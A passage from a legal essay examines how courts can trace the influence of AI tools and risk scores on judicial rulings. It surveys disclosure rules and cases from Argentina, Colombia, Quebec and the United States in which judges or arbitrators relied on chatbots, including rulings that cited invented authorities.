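A log is more useful for ruling out an influence. If the hearing recording shows the judge announcing detention at 10:14 and the log shows that the judge first opened the model at 10:21, the model can't have caused that decision. It could still have kept the judge from changing the decision while writing it up. If the page with the label never appeared on screen, the judge probably didn't learn of the label there, though the prosecutor might have mentioned it in court.

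### Writing down a decision before opening the tool

A judge could fill part of this gap by recording a provisional decision before opening the tool. Suppose a clerk covers the risk score, and the judge writes at 10:16: "Release with weekly visits. Worried about the missed date." The judge then looks at the score, opens the model and signs a detention order at 10:34. This is strong evidence that something in those 18 minutes changed the outcome, and the tools are the obvious candidates. A note reading "Detain, two convictions" would instead suggest that the judge needed neither tool to decide on detention.

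A note made after the judge has seen the label but before opening the model can isolate only the model's effect. If the ruling differs from the note, the model may not be the cause, since judges sometimes change their minds just by thinking for longer. And if the model pointed the judge to an overlooked document in the file, it changed the ruling for the better.

Notes from many cases would help separate the tool's effect from ordinary second thoughts. Suppose a court randomly picks 200 of 400 cases in which the judge may open the model after writing the note, and the judge works without it in the rest. The judge departs from the note in 14 cases with the model and 6 without it, so about 8 of the 14 changes are due to the model. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the chance that the model was needed for any one of those 14 changes is at least 57%, if we know nothing else about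 the case.

Writing a view down may also make the judge more reluctant to abandon it, which protects against anchoring on the tool's answer but could make the judge ignore a good argument. A busy judge may start writing the note after looking at the tool, or write "undecided" every time. The habit Scheindlin describes comes close to this practice, since a judge who emails a clerk "deny the motion" before any draft exists has made a dated record of the decision without extra work.

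### Rules on recording and disclosing AI use

Court authorities have begun to require or recommend records of AI use, but their requirements and recommendations vary widely. Colombia's rules are among the most demanding. When judges or staff use generative AI in work that affects a substantive decision, the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) requires them to name the tool, model and provider in the file or the decision. They must also give the date, the purpose and the prompts, and mark text the tool produced, for example with quotation marks or italics.

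In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may mention it there but doesn't have to, under the National Council of Justice (CNJ)'s *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Menna Barreto (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The resolution also requires systems that courts buy to offer the option of deleting prompts or never storing them, so an auditor might learn that a judge used a model but not what the judge asked. In November 2025, a working group was still preparing guidance on prompts, according to minutes from CNJ (2025).

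U.S. federal courts have only interim guidance on AI, issued in July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes as general suggestions. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of it, and to whom. Heise's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* calls the guidance surprisingly vague.

International bodies have also published standards. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from a Council of Europe commission, say that courts should clearly document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making. They also say that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling it assisted. According to Fortune (2024), UNESCO's 2024 draft guidelines called for judges to state when and how they used AI. UNESCO's final guidelines set out principles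 such as transparency and auditability, and Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* notes that they also ask courts to periodically assess how their members use AI.

| Rule | That someone used a tool | Prompts | The tool's text in the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Must appear in the file or decision | Must be disclosed | Must be marked |
| Brazil | Automatic internal record, with mention in the ruling optional | Purchased systems must allow deletion | Logs label automatically produced documents |
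| US federal guidance | Users should consider disclosure | No specific duty described | No specific duty described |
| CEPEJ | Should be documented | Detailed logs recommended | Parties should know which elements AI assisted |

In Colombia, the detention judge would have had to disclose the one-sided prompt and put nearly the whole ruling in quotation marks. The defence lawyer could then have argued that the judge never asked the model for reasons to release the defendant. In Brazil, the lawyer might never have learned that the judge used a model.

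Even Colombia's rule covers only the parts of an answer the judge uses. If the model had recommended release in a paragraph the judge deleted, the judge would not have to reproduce it. The judge must also disclose the date of use but not whether they had already decided, although months earlier the country's Constitutional Court had treated that timing as important. None of these disclosures would show what led the judge to the ruling.

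### Confidentiality, independence and concealment

The main objection to full records is that they expose confidential deliberations. Judges need to try out bad ideas in private, and a prompt such as "I want to detain him but can't say why" would embarrass the judge who wrote it. Prompts may also contain personal information about defendants and witnesses. A guide from DC Courts, Washington's local courts, tells judges to avoid giving AI tools information that could disclose internal deliberations. This is a sensible security measure, but it discourages judges from writing the prompts that would reveal most about how they reached a decision.

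Courts could keep logs sealed unless an appeal court had a specific reason to open them, which would protect most deliberations while preserving a record to investigate. CEPEJ recommends both keeping detailed logs and destroying data after a set period. These recommendations are compatible if the period is longer than the time a party has to appeal. Logging would not help a defendant who learns about the tool only after the court has deleted the prompts.

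Logs also give whoever can read them power over judges. If court administrators can see which judges reject the tool's recommendations, judges may start to follow the recommendations to avoid questions, and the log would then increase the influence it was meant to measure. CEPEJ tries to prevent this by stating that judges need not specifically justify departing from an AI recommendation and should be able to opt out of receiving such recommendations. The problem is hard to solve. Defenders of judicial independence have reason to worry when a senator questions a judge about how a draft was produced, but in CorMedix, Neals gave his fullest public explanation only after a senator had done so.

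Disclosure rules are least effective when people have something to hide. The CorMedix intern told nobody about using AI, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi at first attributed the mistakes in a withdrawn order to "clerical errors". A court's log also doesn't record what a judge types into an AI tool on a private phone. Brazil lets judges subscribe to commercial tools if their court provides none, and relies on them to report it. An appeal court could therefore wrongly conclude from an empty official log that no AI was involved. Punishing every judge who admits to using AI would probably discourage disclosure further.

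AI-text detectors could help a court check its disclosures without accusing any individual. If judges disclosed AI use in 2% of the court's rulings and a detector with few false alarms flagged 15%, the court would know that its disclosures were badly incomplete or that judges were copying a lot of AI-written text from the parties.

Judges who know that others will read their prompts may write them with those readers in mind. A judge who has already decided to detain someone could ask the model for a balanced assessment of detention and release, skip the half about release, and copy the rest. The log would then make it look as if the judge had weighed both options fairly before deciding.

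## Whether a ruling must be traceable to be valid

An appeal court may have to assess a ruling without knowing how it came about, because nobody kept the prompts or because the judge wrote them for show. It can annul the ruling for that reason, or find some ground for letting it stand. Courts in Argentina, Colombia and the United States have taken four approaches, though none of them used the labels given here. Under the trace test, a court asks whether anyone can follow how the judge arrived at the reasons. Under the written-reasons test, it asks only whether the reasons in the ruling are good enough. Under the timing test, it asks whether the judge decided before consulting the tool. Under the independent-support test, it asks whether other factors support the outcome without the tool.

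### The trace test

On October 15, 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, annulled a robbery conviction because of a line the trial judge had forgotten to delete. In November 2023, someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Nearby cameras filmed a man in blue overalls and dark glasses, and a grey Renault Clio. A police investigator who watched the footage said he recognised the defendant. A forensic expert could not make a formal comparison from the images but concluded that the man closely resembled the defendant. Three witnesses supported the defendant's claim that he had been working in another town.

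The defendant's lawyer argued that the footage and the expert's report were both invalid. At the trial, the prosecution had introduced no record of how the police obtained the footage, and the report's date differed from the one in the notice to the defence. The trial judge rejected both objections in part IV of the written ruling and sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison. The line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared just above part IV. The defence's appeal didn't mention this line, but the appeal judges found it when they looked up how the trial judge had answered the objections.

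Each of the three wrote a separate vote. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. A conviction is valid only if the judge whom the law appoints decides the case and gives reasons for the decision.
2. The defendant and the appeal court must be able to check that those reasons come from the judge's own reasoning.
3. The judge used a chatbot for the part of the ruling that upheld the main evidence.
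4. The record doesn't show which chatbot it was, what the judge asked or which citations it removed, so nobody can make this check.
5. Reasons that nobody can check in this way count as no reasons.
6. The conviction is therefore void.

The first premise is settled law in Argentina. Only a judge appointed under an existing law may try a defendant, a guarantee that lawyers there call the natural judge. Chubut's code of criminal procedure also forbids judges to delegate decisions, even to their own staff. The third premise is nearly certain. One of the appeal judges, Martín Zacchino, considered whether an assistant had sent the text, but the trial judge had no assistant. The text was also in the neutral Spanish typical of chatbots, with "tienes" where an Argentine would normally write "tenés".

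None of the three considered it proved that the judge had delegated the decision to the tool. Carina Estefanía thought the sentence and the text below it pointed to probable delegation. Zacchino could not tell whether the tool had tidied up the judge's writing or devised the legal solution. Hernán Dal Verme wrote that the judge might have wanted to improve the prose and hide the borrowed citations, or might have delegated the decision outright. The chamber annulled the conviction because it could not determine what the tool had contributed.

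Dal Verme gave the best argument for the second premise. The defendant had an earlier conviction, which had no bearing on whether the police had obtained the footage properly. If the judge's prompt mentioned it, the tool might have been more likely to reject the objections. The defence could not complain about this without seeing the prompt. The trial judge had also committed himself to something like the second premise when he opened his ruling by saying that he would write in plain language so that the defendant could understand "the path that led me to this position" and check it.

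The fifth premise is much harder to accept. One argument in Part IV is that the defence never explained how the missing records had harmed it, and that argument is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Zacchino himself quotes a definition under which a ruling lacks reasons if the judge fails to express them, even if the judge's private reasoning was impeccable. If impeccable private reasoning can't make a ruling valid, it isn't obvious why a ruling with sound written reasons should be invalid because the judge's private reasoning is unknown.

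No one can trace how a judge reasons without AI, either. Estefanía ends her vote with a passage from the Italian jurist Piero Calamandrei, who wrote that judges join law and fact "mysteriously", in the "sealed crucible" of the spirit. She quotes it to show what machines lack, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand that reasoning be traceable.

A defender of the chamber could argue that the fifth premise is a rule about who bears the consequences of a missing record. Only the judge could have kept the prompt, so its loss should count against the ruling. That would be fairer if someone had told judges to keep their prompts. Chubut's AI directives, in the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025), had been in force for two months when the trial judge ruled. They forbid delegation and require users to review all output and protect personal data. The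 judge seems not to have protected personal data, since part IV contained names. The directives mention transparency as an aim, but they don't require anyone to record a prompt or disclose the use of AI. Estefanía inferred a duty to disclose from the general principles. Another province, La Pampa, has since adopted a protocol that requires judges and officials to identify documents they produce with AI assistance, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

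The rule would also affect many rulings. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that administrative courts in the neighbouring province of Río Negro, whose protocol was a model for Chubut's directives, used AI assistance in 3,461 of 4,373 rulings (79%) in the first half of 2026. If a missing prompt were enough to annul a ruling, the validity of most of these rulings would depend on whether the courts had kept the prompts.

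The chamber's test also depends on the judge being careless, as Estefanía acknowledged when she wrote that without the stray sentence "we would never have discovered" the use of AI. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, accepts this but still defends traceability as a necessary condition, arguing that no control eliminates fraud entirely. That is a good argument for making judges keep records, but a weaker one for annulling a ruling when a record that no rule required is missing.

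### The written-reasons test

The prosecutors appealed to the court that had issued the directives. On March 13, 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, five judges of the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed the annulment. They argued first that doubt about how the judge produced the ruling is not grounds for annulling it, because the province's code of criminal procedure allows annulment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm.

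The judges held that an appeal court reviews whether the reasons a judge expresses are rational, sufficient and consistent. Everything that comes before those reasons are expressed is part of the judge's deliberation, including reading, conversations with other lawyers and the use of software. The code makes deliberation secret, so judges don't have to account for the materials they used or discarded. Having to do so would take away some of their freedom to decide. A judge who ignores the AI directives breaches an official duty, but the directives don't create new grounds for annulment. Being unable to reconstruct how a ruling was drafted does not by itself prove that a tool replaced the judge's judgement or that the defence was harmed.

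The Superior Tribunal therefore accepts the chamber's first premise, that judging can't be delegated, but rejects the second by denying that anyone is entitled to check where the reasons came from. According to the five judges, the chamber should have accepted that the decision and its reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict. The fifth premise depends on the second, so it also fails, and the missing prompt no longer matters.

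This approach has an advantage over the trace test because it treats a careless judge and a tidy one alike. It also leaves the defence plenty to challenge. Part IV describes the camera footage as "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino noted that nobody played it at the trial. Estefanía pointed out that part IV reads as if the judge had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid. An appeal court can find both faults by comparing the ruling with the trial record, and they would be equally serious if the judge had written every word.

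The test's weakness is that a defendant who suspects a tool decided the case must show a substantial effect on his rights or concrete harm, but may not examine the deliberations that contain the evidence. Good written reasons are also weaker evidence of how a judge reached a ruling than they used to be, because a language model can now write competent reasons for either side.

The five judges also say that human control over a tool must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling. Under their own rule of secrecy, this seems hard for anyone to check. "Prior" means only that the judge must check the output before issuing the ruling, not that the judge must reach a decision before opening the tool. It is the easiest part to check, since a log could show whether the judge had time to read the output before signing.

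Mistakes that a careful reader would have removed are sometimes evidence that a judge did not exercise "critical" control. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes from the stray sentence that the Esquel judge exercised none. That goes too far, because the judge could have read the answer closely on his screen and then copied one line too many. The false statement about the footage is better evidence, since a judge who had sat through the trial should have noticed it. Whether control was "real" depends on what the judge was thinking, which neither a log nor the text can establish.

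A disciplinary inquiry might reveal more, because investigators could ask the judge for his conversation with the chatbot without reopening the conviction. The chamber had referred his conduct to the Superior Tribunal, which supervises the province's judges, and Giammalva Bonfigli notes that the referral remained in effect after the reversal. But the Superior Tribunal's statement that judges need not account for their materials is so broad that a judge might refuse to hand over the conversation. A more sensible reading of the secrecy rule would protect rulings from the parties' attacks but let supervisors inspect sealed records. Otherwise nobody could enforce the duty of control except against judges who make visible mistakes.

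The case went back to Esquel, where a panel with new members must decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence and the sentence. The reversal settled neither the validity of the footage nor the defendant's guilt. Giammalva Bonfigli's article, published in July 2026, mentions no decision by the new panel, and none seems to have been reported since.

### The American rule against questioning judges

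US courts have a similar rule, although they developed it to stop people from questioning judges. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), a dispute over a merchant's will, the Supreme Court had to determine what an earlier court had decided. It refused to consider testimony the trial judge had given six years later about which questions he had considered. The Court said that a judge's testimony about "what he had in mind at the time of the decision" should not overturn a judgment.

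*United States v. Morgan* (1941) extended this protection to officials who act much like judges. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers questioned him under oath about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because questioning a judge like this would destroy judicial responsibility.

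In 1936, in an earlier round of the same dispute, the court had held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary therefore had to consider the evidence himself, but the parties could not normally question him about whether he had. Chubut's highest court has likewise combined a duty with a protection against inquiry. The American rule has an exception, at least for officials. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that courts may require officials to explain themselves if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A prompt telling a model to decide the case would be a much stronger showing than a stray line from a chatbot, which might show only carelessness.

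The two American cases rest on different concerns, and only one clearly applies to AI records. *Fayerweather* protects judgments from what a judge remembers years later. People are poor at identifying the causes of their own decisions, so excluding such testimony loses less than it might seem to. A saved prompt doesn't depend on memory, so this concern hardly applies to it. *Morgan* protects the freedom to deliberate, which a judge might lose if the parties could read every prompt. This is a reason to restrict who may see the records, but the records could still be informative.

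### The timing test

Estefanía wrote that she had found no earlier case of a judge using an AI assistant to develop the grounds of a ruling. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia, the country's highest constitutional court, had decided such a case fourteen months earlier in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). A mother living in extreme poverty had sued her health insurer on behalf of her autistic son to make it waive his fees, pay for transport to his therapy and guarantee comprehensive treatment. A municipal judge granted her protection in December 2022. An appeal judge reviewed the insurer's obligations and confirmed the decision in January 2023. The appeal ruling included a section that reproduced questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

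The Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or an AI had decided the appeal. It concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he used it only after reaching and justifying his decision. On this reasoning, a tool can't have made a decision that the judge had already made, so he did not delegate the decision, and his use of ChatGPT did not invalidate the ruling.

In the court's summary, the order of the written ruling supports the second premise. The appeal judge first stated his position, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and then concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He announced his questions to ChatGPT only after that. The judge also told the court that he had used ChatGPT as "one more working tool" after making up his mind (quoted in Giammalva Bonfigli).

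Neither kind of evidence is strong. A written ruling puts its parts in an order that readers can follow, whatever order the judge worked in. Judges who start from a hunch, as Hutcheson said he did, still put the rules before the conclusion. In his statement, the judge described his own thinking when the validity of his ruling depended on the answer. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that if judges may consult AI only after deciding, they can always say they decided first. The appeal judge's openness about ChatGPT suggests good faith but doesn't establish whether he decided before consulting it.

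The history of the case is better evidence for the court's conclusion. The municipal judge had already granted the mother protection, and the appeal judge confirmed that ruling, so he probably didn't need a tool to reach it. ChatGPT may still have made a difference, since a confident answer could have removed doubts he had. But the history is evidence from outside the appeal judge's own account, which the timing test otherwise lacks.

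The first premise is true but incomplete, because a tool consulted after the decision can still discourage the judge from reconsidering or supply the reasons given in the ruling. The judge in the invented detention case would therefore pass the timing test, although his ruling contains a rationalisation. A judge who asked a tool for contrary precedents before deciding, and read each one, might have trouble passing. The Colombian court said only that its case did not raise the question of whether earlier consultation would make a ruling invalid.

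The court treated openness about AI as a separate duty. According to a press bulletin from the Corte Constitucional (2024), judges must state what they used a tool for, how far they used it and where its output appears in the decision. They must also be able to account for its origin and for why they needed it, and must verify the information it produces. The appeal judge had printed his questions and the answers, but the court found that he had not fully met these duties of transparency and responsibility. It also found that he had protected the family's privacy, since he had entered no personal data. The court still let the ruling stand, much as Chubut's highest court later separated breaches of its directives from the validity of a conviction.

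The court let the ruling stand and ordered Colombia's Higher Council of the Judiciary to issue guidance within four months. The council's rules on disclosing prompts followed, so the judgment did more to make future rulings traceable than to establish what had happened in this one. Ámbito Jurídico has published the council's plain summary of the judgment, which the court also told the council to circulate to every court in the country.

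If the Esquel chamber had applied the timing test, it might have upheld the conviction. The trial judge announced a guilty verdict aloud at the end of the trial, said that he had dealt with the objections to the evidence, and gave his written reasons later. Dal Verme looked in the recorded verdict for reasons that could replace part IV and found none. But the timing test requires the judge to have decided first, and a public announcement is much better evidence of that than the order of paragraphs. The announcement still wouldn't rule out an earlier conversation with the chatbot.

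### The independent-support test

*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, concerned a risk score that everyone knew the judge had seen. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated his risk as high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment.

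Loomis asked for a new sentence. He argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula the developer kept secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly used sex as a factor. The judge replied that the score had only corroborated his other findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other factors, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision outside prison. The sentencing judge therefore has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court found that the judge in this case had done so, which meant the score had not been decisive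 and Loomis had received due process. The court also required future reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its formula.

The weak step is inferring that the score was not determinative because the ruling had other support. The judge in the detention case could truthfully list the two convictions even if only the label had changed his mind. The judge in Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but such a claim is hard to verify, even for the person making it. It is also slightly at odds with the sentencing hearing, where he named the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation.

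COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal record as well as an interview. A judge who lists the record as a separate factor can count the same convictions twice and still satisfy the court's requirement that other factors "independently" support the sentence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a reader can't tell from a sentencing transcript whether a judge considered the score or relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson said the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS works. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would at least show whether a judge understood the score, but not how much it affected the sentence.

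The test is still useful for a narrower purpose. If the other factors are too weak to support the sentence, the appeal court can set it aside without determining what influenced the judge. The defendant also gets a list of factors to dispute, and a judge who has to write that list may notice that it contains little besides the score.

The test would probably have helped the prosecution if applied to part IV of the Esquel ruling. Before the trial, the preliminary-stage judge had rejected in writing the defence's objections to the footage and the report. He had left the reliability of the camera times for the trial and found that the date of the report did not invalidate it. His reasons supported admitting the evidence and, as far as anyone knows, were written without help from the trial judge's chatbot. But they could not show that the trial judge had considered the objections himself, which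 was the chamber's concern.

### A judge who delegates everything

Suppose the judge in the detention case never opens the file. He sends it to a model from a private phone with the prompt "Decide this case and write the ruling", signs the answer unread and deletes the conversation. The ruling contains no stray line from the model and doesn't mention AI. A second judge studies the file, decides on detention, has a model improve the wording, checks every sentence and accidentally leaves in the line "Here is the revised version". He keeps no record of the prompt.

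| Test | Judge who delegates everything and deletes the evidence | Judge who decides alone and leaves a stray line |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Passes, because nobody suspects a tool | Fails if the line introduces a central part of the ruling |
| Written reasons | Passes if the model wrote adequate reasons | Passes if the reasons are adequate |
| Timing | Passes if nobody asks, or if he lies convincingly | Passes if the court believes him |
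| Independent support | Passes if the model listed enough other factors | Passes if he listed enough other factors |

Only the trace test distinguishes between the two rulings, and it annuls the wrong one. Strictly speaking, the first judge's reasoning is even less traceable than the second's. But the Esquel argument also needs its third premise, that the judge used a tool, and the first judge's ruling gives the appeal court no reason to believe he did.

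The first ruling passes the other three tests for different reasons. Under the written-reasons test, it doesn't matter who wrote a sound argument. The timing test depends on when the judge decided, and a judge who never decided anything can still claim to have decided early. A model would also naturally put the rules before the conclusion, the order that reassured the Colombian court. The independent-support test requires a list of factors, which the model can write from the file, along with a sentence saying the court would have reached the same result anyway.

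A stricter trace test would require judges to state in every ruling whether they used AI and, if so, to identify a stored record. The first judge would then have to lie in an official document. Giammalva Bonfigli proposes something close to this, with a log of the tool's use, notice to the parties, and a declaration by the judge that he has reviewed the text and adopts it as his own. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that the declaration wouldn't prove that the judge checked anything. It would make being caught more serious, but the first judge would still pass the test until someone caught him.

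The tests apply differently if the evidence surfaces later. Suppose a backup of the phone turns up, with the prompt and a timestamp showing that the judge signed eight seconds after the answer arrived. Under the trace test, the ruling would be void. It should also fail the timing test, because the judge had made no earlier decision. The independent-support test would fit poorly, because *Loomis* involved a judge who considered a score, and the court assumed that a judge had weighed the other factors. An American court would more likely ask whether the defendant had received a decision from a judge at all.

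The result in Chubut is less clear. The Superior Tribunal says that judging can't be delegated and that an untraceable draft does not "by itself" prove that a tool replaced the judge, which implies that other evidence could. But it also says that the chamber should have accepted the reasons as the trial judge's own. This makes more sense as a presumption that outside evidence can defeat than as an absolute rule, which would force an appeal court to uphold a ruling that everyone knew a machine had made and so make the ban on delegation meaningless. On that reading, both Chubut courts would annul a ruling if someone proved delegation, but they disagree about what should happen when nobody can find out. The Esquel chamber would annul the ruling, while the Superior Tribunal would let it stand and leave the defendant to bear the risk.

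## Who answers when the reasoning cannot be traced

The 23-year-old in the detention case, who bears that risk, can still ask a higher court to undo the order, a disciplinary body to punish the judge, or the court to explain what part the risk score and the language model played. A higher court can undo an order that contains a bad enough mistake without knowing what caused the ruling. A disciplinary body has to establish what the judge did, such as signing a draft unread, but it need not prove that the draft changed the outcome. To give the defendant an explanation, the court has to name the causes of the ruling, and this is the request courts are least able to meet.

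### An award built on invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose in place of a judge. A care home operator claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a Montreal health authority for places it had kept available before its first resident arrived. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the operator gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

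Justice Martin Sheehan, who heard the challenge, could not review the merits. Quebec law doesn't let a court annul an award for poor reasoning, so he could not apply the written-reasons test. A court can annul an award if the arbitrator seriously departed from the procedure the parties had agreed on. These parties had to choose from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to a decision by the one they chose, so handing the decision to a tool would be such a departure. Sheehan therefore had to decide how the award was made, but his judgment mentions no prompt, draft or log.

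In his own analysis, Jeanniot relied on one article, three court decisions and one earlier award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. Sheehan concluded from these citations that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The health authority argued that such a finding required an expert witness. Sheehan disagreed, because the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities and anyone could look up the references.

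The invented authorities are much stronger evidence for the finding about review than for the finding about delegation, because anyone who had looked up those citations would have removed them. But Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* quotes a later account from Jeanniot, who said that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". If so, he had decided the case before he used the tool, and the tool did not cause the outcome. The award describes what each invented decision held, so the additions went beyond footnotes, but that doesn't show whether the tool supplied the argument or only added authorities to one Jeanniot had already written.

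Sheehan also had to consider whether the failure affected the result, since a formal irregularity that could have had no effect is not enough. He reasoned that a party could reasonably think a closer check of the authorities would have led Jeanniot to reconsider, and so concluded that the failure probably had a major effect.

That is a but-for test, and it sensibly compares what happened with what an arbitrator who checked his citations would have done. But the evidence for the answer is thin, and the judgment supports "might have changed the result" better than "probably did". Earlier in the same judgment, Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contract clause requiring notice of a claim within 120 days. An arbitrator who checked properly might have found that real decision and dismissed the claim anyway. The opposite result was also possible, since another arbitrator had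 decided the same question the other way.

English law requires roughly that much. According to Mayer Brown, a party must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. One of the French grounds looks harder to prove, because the party would have to show that AI effectively replaced the arbitrator or determined the outcome. A court applying that ground would have to reconstruct how the AI affected the decision.

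Sheehan wrote that awards with wrong references would not always be overturned, for instance if AI was used minimally or on a minor issue. He added that an appeal court might uphold a correct decision despite a procedural fault, but left that question open. Both points would make it hard for the 23-year-old to use the judgment, because a judge decided his case and the ruling cites a missed court date that really happened.

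*AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026) raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such glaring errors. The lawyer Jeffrey Hamera told Simson that the case was "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had not followed current practice in checking citations. Legal products increasingly check citations, so fewer decisions delegated to AI will leave this kind of evidence.

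### Taking a case away from a judge

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a US appeals court faced similar errors in a judge's order. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case. It also cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record and quoted four phrases that the law doesn't contain.

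The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that kept the original date and refused to restore the first one to the public docket. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes. The corrected version still cited an appeals court decision that does not exist. In August, he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked parts of the law while the case continued.

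Wingate explained the errors that October in a letter quoted by the Star Herald, after Senator Grassley had written to him. He wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "to synthesize publicly available information on the docket" and that an early draft had gone out by mistake. His account explains why nobody caught the errors, but not how a summary of the docket came to include eleven plaintiffs who weren't on it.

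At the appeal hearing in August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the false material "didn't infect" Judge Wingate's "ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). A full reconstruction would have to answer that question. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, replied that it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He also argued that Wingate had decided before the AI draft existed. The Colombian Constitutional Court had accepted the same argument about timing, but in that case the judge made the claim himself, and an earlier ruling in the same direction supported it. McDuff, by contrast, was describing another person's thinking on behalf of the side that had won.

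On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the August injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Reports of its opinion mention no finding about when Wingate decided or what the clerk's draft contributed. The panel objected to the fabrications and to what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. An appeals court can find a misreading by comparing the ruling with the precedent, regardless of who or what wrote the ruling.

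Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the governing law, as quoted by Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. He did not choose between the two possibilities, and did not need to, because the remedy was the same either way. He also suggested a motive, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The invented plaintiffs are poor evidence for that causal claim, since carelessness would explain them at least as well. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which contains the orders, so only two of the three judges endorsed the harsher language.

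Arrington reports that the panel applied both of the circuit's tests for reassignment and found both met. Neither test requires a finding about what caused the ruling. Under one, a court considers whether the judge could set aside the rejected views, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice and whether it would waste too much work. Under the other, the court considers whether the facts might lead a reasonable observer to doubt the judge's impartiality.

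Reassignment is especially useful when a ruling's reasoning cannot be traced, because a new judge who starts from the parties' arguments is much less likely to be affected by whatever influenced Wingate. Sending a case back to the same judge lacks this advantage. But the new judge has to learn the case from scratch, and the Fifth Circuit calls the power to reassign extraordinary. An appeal court is unlikely to use it every time a defendant suspects that a chatbot wrote a detention order.

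Evidence of the visible errors nearly disappeared, too. The panel called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later filing.

### Suing or disciplining the judge

The Fifth Circuit's opinion imposed no sanction on Wingate, but courts often do sanction lawyers who file invented citations. Mayer Brown describes a March 2026 case in which the Sixth Circuit imposed punitive fines of $15,000 on both lawyers over at least two dozen invented citations. The court said a lawyer must have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. A lawyer who fails to check breaks this rule even if the false citation fooled nobody, so the court doesn't need to determine what the citation caused.

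Suing a judge for damages is much harder. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, claiming that the judge had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges are immune from such lawsuits unless they clearly lacked jurisdiction or their act was not judicial. The man argued that a ruling made without human thought can't be a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates everything has no jurisdiction.

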